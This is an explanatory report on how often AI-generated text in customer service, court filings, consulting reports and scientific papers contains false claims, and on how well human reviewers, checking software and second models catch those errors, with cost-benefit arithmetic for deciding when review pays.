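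Telling customers that they were chatting with a bot would not by itself have protected Air Canada. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and the tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer.

### Error rates in customer service

None of these customer-service cases includes a count of correct replies, so they don't show how common errors are. If two firms' assistants each sent a million replies a year, and one made 10 serious errors while the other made 100,000, each firm could still end up in the news once, with stories that looked the same. Strange or expensive errors are also more likely to be covered, while ordinary ones may go unreported because nobody notices or can prove them. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a customer without one might have given up.

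In the AI Village, most of about 300 emails contained errors, which gives a rough error rate. But those agents were promoting their own projects to strangers, with open-ended goals and little supervision. An assistant that answers delivery questions from a firm's order database has a much easier job, so the Village's error rate is weak evidence of how often such an assistant would make mistakes.

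A firm deciding whether to automate its replies should also count its staff's errors in the same way as the model's, because even careful professionals can make mistakes in formal documents. The decision in *Moffatt* contains two addition errors. The two tickets cost 794.98 and 845.38 dollars, for a total of 1,640.36, but the tribunal used 1,630.36. It also added a fare of 380 dollars, charges of 62.12 and tax of 22.11 to get 474.23 instead of 464.23. Both errors reduced the award, so Moffatt received 20 dollars less than the tribunal's own figures support.

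Companies that report success may measure speed rather than accuracy. L'Oréal's AI customer-service tools cut the time spent on each case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code, and can now type a prompt instead. Shoppers at L'Oréal's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can also track orders and get answers.

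This is a substantial gain, but handling time does not measure how many answers were wrong. A confident false answer can end a conversation faster than an honest "I'll find out", which would improve the figure. In the discount example, a human adviser was also still handling the case. Order tracking is closer to unsupervised use, but the tool can presumably copy the status from a database, so the model has less to invent.

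Reports of failure can be just as hard to turn into an error rate. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that the payments company Klarna had reversed its plan to replace all its human customer-service agents after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations. The reversal suggests the problems were serious, but the number of complaints would mean little without the number of conversations. Goldman also reports that Cursor users cancelled their subscriptions, but not how many did or how many correct replies Sam had sent.

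OpenAI reports ChatGPT's errors as a share of its replies, but those replies come from general conversation, not customer support. It found a major false claim in 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's replies. That rate would be too high for many firms' support desks, though an assistant with the firm's current policies could do better.

A firm can estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of all sent messages and checking every claim against its records. Checking only the messages that drew complaints would miss errors that customers didn't notice. A small sample may contain no errors by chance. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its messages contain an error, a firm would have to check about 300 and find no errors.

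## What checking before sending catches and misses

If a firm finds too many errors in a sample of its messages, it will probably ask an employee to approve each message before it goes out. But lawyers, consultants, journalists and scientists already take responsibility for what they submit or publish, and some in each profession have still missed false statements from language models.

### Errors that got past a responsible person

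Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It listed about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

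These totals can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many inventions went unnoticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and it does not track every fake citation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Many of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI-written filing, so this ratio is a poor guide to how often such filings contain inventions. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 British cases, some only suspected, and this count can't be turned into a rate either.

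Most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves in court and may have had nobody to check their work. But more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In the best known of these, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side challenged them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

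In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. KPMG withdrew it in 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed its claims about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Of the rest, 28 had altered titles or other false details and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells software that finds such errors, but the *Financial Times* verified the ones in KPMG's report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*.

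The report also misused real sources. GPTZero found likely sources for 33 of the citations and judged that 12 supported KPMG's claims, 7 partly supported them and 14 did not. For example, KPMG cited a page about "agents" at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, but the agents on that page were people. A reviewer who only checked that the page existed would have missed this. An automated search had picked out the report, so these figures don't show how often KPMG's reports contain such errors. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) describes fake footnotes in four reports from another large consulting firm, but that count doesn't show how common they are in the firm's reports either.

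On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation also appeared in print, and the paper did not correct it until 1 May. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 10 May, says that an AI tool had presented its own summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation. It adds, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." An editor would have seen a plausible remark from a politician who holds similar views, and could have found the error only by checking a recording or transcript. An error rate can't be estimated from this one correction, because it's not known how many articles relied on AI summaries.

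### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide better measurements, because researchers can look up whether a cited work exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles were impossible to find even before language models existed, so they counted only the increase since then as invented. In August 2025 this came to 0.27% of references in biomedical journal articles on PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming the trends continued through December, they estimated that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

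A separate audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references, 4,046 among 97.1 million (about one in 24,000), according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Both audits used PubMed Central and found that invented references have become much more common, but the *Lancet* rate for the end of 2025 works out at about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for August. The methods explain at least part of the gap. The *Lancet* team verified only references that had a DOI or PubMed number, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out, and an invented reference may well have neither. Zhao and colleagues' increase could include some real works that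 their search missed.

Most invented references get through the checks on scientific papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, get past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints with the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so these figures mainly show that experts can approve a paper without looking up each reference. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the published papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

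### A survey of finance staff

Errors in business documents are harder to count because outsiders rarely see the documents. In September 2026 Macabacus, which sells software for preparing financial models and presentations, published a survey of its users. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.

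The survey does not fully support the headline. Respondents reported what they believed, several could work at the same firm, and errors that reached only an internal decision-maker also counted. Macabacus has an interest in the result, since firms that worry about errors may buy software to prevent them. Randall says the company surveyed its 75,000 users but does not say how many replied.

The 46% figure is also ambiguous. Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose "probably, but no one noticed", which would be about 29% of all respondents. But the 46% could instead be a share of all respondents. The 38% outside the 62% were confident that no error had got out, so that reading would leave 16% who were certain that one had. Under either reading, many respondents suspected errors that nobody had found. The figure is worth checking against the Macabacus report before quoting it.

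### Why reviewers miss errors

To remove a false claim, a reviewer has to notice it, doubt it, look it up and correct it. In one experiment, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix it properly. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

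PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes the same test and confirms that at least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft. The experiment was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because a wrong reply would not have harmed a real patient. But they had medical training and only 18 drafts to read.

Fluent writing may make errors harder to notice. A clumsy sentence in a human draft can be a sign that the writer was in a hurry, but a language model's false sentences are as fluent as its true ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language makes people trust AI too much, but found no study that tested this directly.

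There is stronger evidence that people defer to automated advice in general, a tendency called automation bias. The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, which shows that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. The percentages do not carry over to customer letters, because the radiologists were judging images and the researchers chose the error rate.

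Niche facts are harder to check because the reviewer often doesn't know them either. An employee who knows that the firm's refund period is 14 days will spot a draft that promises 30. If the draft gives a minor official's birthday, the employee has to look it up, and may have as much trouble finding a reliable page as the model did. People also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Reviewers may therefore check niche facts less carefully, even though models get them wrong more often.

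Checking works much better when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note can usually remember what was said. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is absent.

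Fatigue probably lowers the catch rate further, although 18 drafts are too few to show how attention changes over a working day. Someone who reads 200 letters a day and finds nothing wrong in most of them has little to keep them alert. The software can also give staff more to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health workers in New York used AI drafts. The system wrote a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts.

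### How far review lowers the error rate

How much review improves the 15-claim letter depends on the share of false claims the reviewer catches. If 2% of claims are false and the reviewer removes 70% of those, 0.6% of the remaining claims are false. Assuming errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a letter then falls from 26% to about 9%. The table shows the same calculation for other catch rates.

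| False claims caught | Error rate per claim after review | Letters with an error | Faulty letters out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 26% | 52 |
| 30% | 1.4% | 19% | 38 |
| 70% | 0.6% | 9% | 17 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 3% | 6 |

The physicians' catch rate was close to the 30% row, where nearly three-quarters of the faulty letters still go out. For fewer than 1% of letters to go out with a false claim, the reviewer would have to catch about 97% of false claims.

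The table assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every false claim. In practice they will probably catch obvious ones and miss obscure ones, so the errors they miss will tend to be those the customer cannot spot either. A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting a few known errors in drafts and counting how many they correct, as long as the system stops the planted drafts before they go out.

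### Checking claims against sources

Software can compare each sentence of a draft with the documents that should support it. In Kamei, Sakata and colleagues' *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), GPT-5 checked 605 sentences against documents about a fictional company. The documents contradicted 48 of the sentences and gave no support for another 56. GPT-5 flagged all 104 and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 501.

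These were favourable conditions, because GPT-5 had also written the documents and the sentences, and the planted errors were clear-cut. Even with the same performance, most flags would be false alarms if errors were rare. If 20 of 1,000 claims were false, GPT-5 would flag all 20 plus about 37 true ones. A reviewer would still save a lot of time by checking 57 claims instead of 1,000, but might start ignoring the flags if about two out of three were wrong.

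Kamei and colleagues then tested whether the flags helped people. Twelve participants had up to five minutes to answer three questions about each topic, with an AI answer on screen and the documents one click away. Without highlighting, they got 78% of the questions right. Highlighting the doubtful sentences in one colour raised this to 84%, and using separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences raised it to 87%, though the gain from the second colour could be due to chance. Adding written explanations did not improve accuracy further, but participants tended to rank that version as the most useful, so reviewers' opinions of a checking tool are not a reliable guide to how well it works. In a smaller follow-up with deliberately wrong highlighting, accuracy was lower.

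Checking works less well on harder material. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* tests models on more than 42,000 examples in two languages, including records of AI agents' actions, and concludes that detecting hallucinations remains unsolved.

The check also has to suit the error. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a free database of court decisions, matches common errors in legal work with the checks that can catch them. A lookup among more than 18 million citations can show that a case does not exist. If the case is real, someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument, and use a separate index to see whether a later court overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case will notice that a filing concedes a point the client needed. Similarly, a database lookup can confirm that an order number in a customer letter exists, but not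 that the letter describes the right order.

A lookup can also fail because its source is wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of invented works have Google Scholar entries because published papers had cited them. A firm has the same problem if it checks letters against an old price list.

Checking software can fail without anyone noticing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 references that were probably fabricated, all in four of the papers. In the first version of the audit, the software had extracted no references from 16 papers, including three of the four with fabrications. If a firm's software reports no errors, someone should confirm that it read the claims.

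False alarms take up staff time too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, started with 464 suspicious references, and manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. The study used a deliberately strict standard of proof, so some of the other 434 may also have been invented.

### Second models and approved text

A firm can also have a second model review the draft. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because they often missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which are also hard for people to spot. A list of what each type of letter must include would help reviewers notice omissions.

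Litvak did not count false alarms, so the number produced by combining several systems is unknown. Reviewers could also catch some errors in the papers by noticing that two passages contradicted each other. A short email with one wrong date may contain no such contradiction.

A second model needs access to the facts to check the first model's claims. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI-written financial briefs, letting it look up a limited number of individual lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the 25 faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. A model that only rereads a message can judge whether it sounds right, but the first model already writes text that sounds right. Asking one model the same question twice also misses false answers that the model repeats.

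The strictest option is to let the model send only approved text. Staff write and check a set of replies in advance, and the model picks one or fills in an order number and date from a database. The model cannot invent a policy this way, but it can still choose the wrong reply, and the approved text can go out of date. Air Canada's chatbot may have given its wrong answer from a script. This method also fails when a customer asks something staff did not foresee, so the model needs a way to pass the question to a person.

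### When a check pays for itself

Checking a message is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost:

(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L* > *C*

Here *q*₀ is the chance that an unchecked message contains an error, *q*₁ is the chance that a checked message still does, *L* is the average loss from a message with an error, and *C* is the cost of checking one message. *L* should include harm to the customer as well as refunds and complaints, or the firm will check too little.

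Suppose an employee earning $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking a 15-claim letter, at a cost of $10. If the employee catches 70% of false claims, the chance of sending a letter with an error falls by about 17.5 percentage points, so the check pays if a faulty letter costs more than about $57 on average. If the employee catches only 30%, the chance falls by about 7 points, and a faulty letter has to cost more than about $140 on average for the same check to pay.

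For court filings, the rule clearly favours looking up citations. A lookup is free and takes a minute or two. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Of these, 158 had a dollar figure for penalties or fees. The median was $3,000 and the largest was above $110,000. These amounts apply only to lawyers who got caught, but even a small chance of such a loss outweighs a minute of work.

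Careful review can take a long time for other documents. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents spent 30 minutes or more checking AI-generated models and content before they went to a client. The firm should also compare a reviewed AI draft with a message that an employee writes alone, since reviewing AI drafts can be worthwhile even if using AI to write them isn't. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the analysis found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that in real use clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and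 that time savings were inconsistent.

### The case for sending some messages unreviewed

By the same rule, a firm should sometimes skip the check. Suppose an assistant copies delivery dates from the order database, 0.1% of its replies are wrong, and each error costs $10 in staff time and goodwill. The expected loss is one cent per reply. Thirty seconds of an employee's time costs about 33 cents, so even a perfect reviewer would cost far more than the errors. The firm can spend that time on letters about disputed bills instead. This calculation holds only if the assistant is limited to delivery dates, because both the error rate and the losses could be much higher if it also answered questions about refunds.

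The comparison should also include employees' own errors. Systematic reviews cited by CIDRAP found that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. That is far more than the share of invented references in either audit, although readers can often still find the work if the error is a misspelt name or a wrong page number. The scoping review found that evaluators often rated AI replies to patients as comparable to clinicians' own or better. A firm whose staff get 3% of claims wrong would improve its letters by using an assistant that gets 2% wrong, if the errors are equally serious.

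Models are also improving. In one test in *Counting the Bandages*, all 120 AI-written drafts had no errors, so the true share of faulty drafts is probably below about 2.5%. The models had the companies' accounts to work from, so the result supports giving models records, but it doesn't show that they remember niche facts.

Charlotin's counts for 2026 have also fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He told Robert that better models and tools are largely responsible, and that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because some decisions enter the database late. The 2026 counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025. More than 200 older decisions must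 have been added since then, and the counts for recent quarters are likely to grow too.

The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law. These are harder to find than invented cases, so a fall in detected errors could partly mean that courts are missing more. In biomedical papers, the rate of invented references was still rising in early 2026, but journals typically take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, so those papers reflect the models of mid-2025.

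Lower error rates make review less valuable and can also make the reviewer less careful. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft when it was told that 3% of drafts were faulty and the true figure was 30%. That experiment tested only an AI, but the radiologists followed bad suggestions after seeing ten good ones. An employee who has approved a thousand correct letters may well have stopped looking things up by the time a wrong one arrives.
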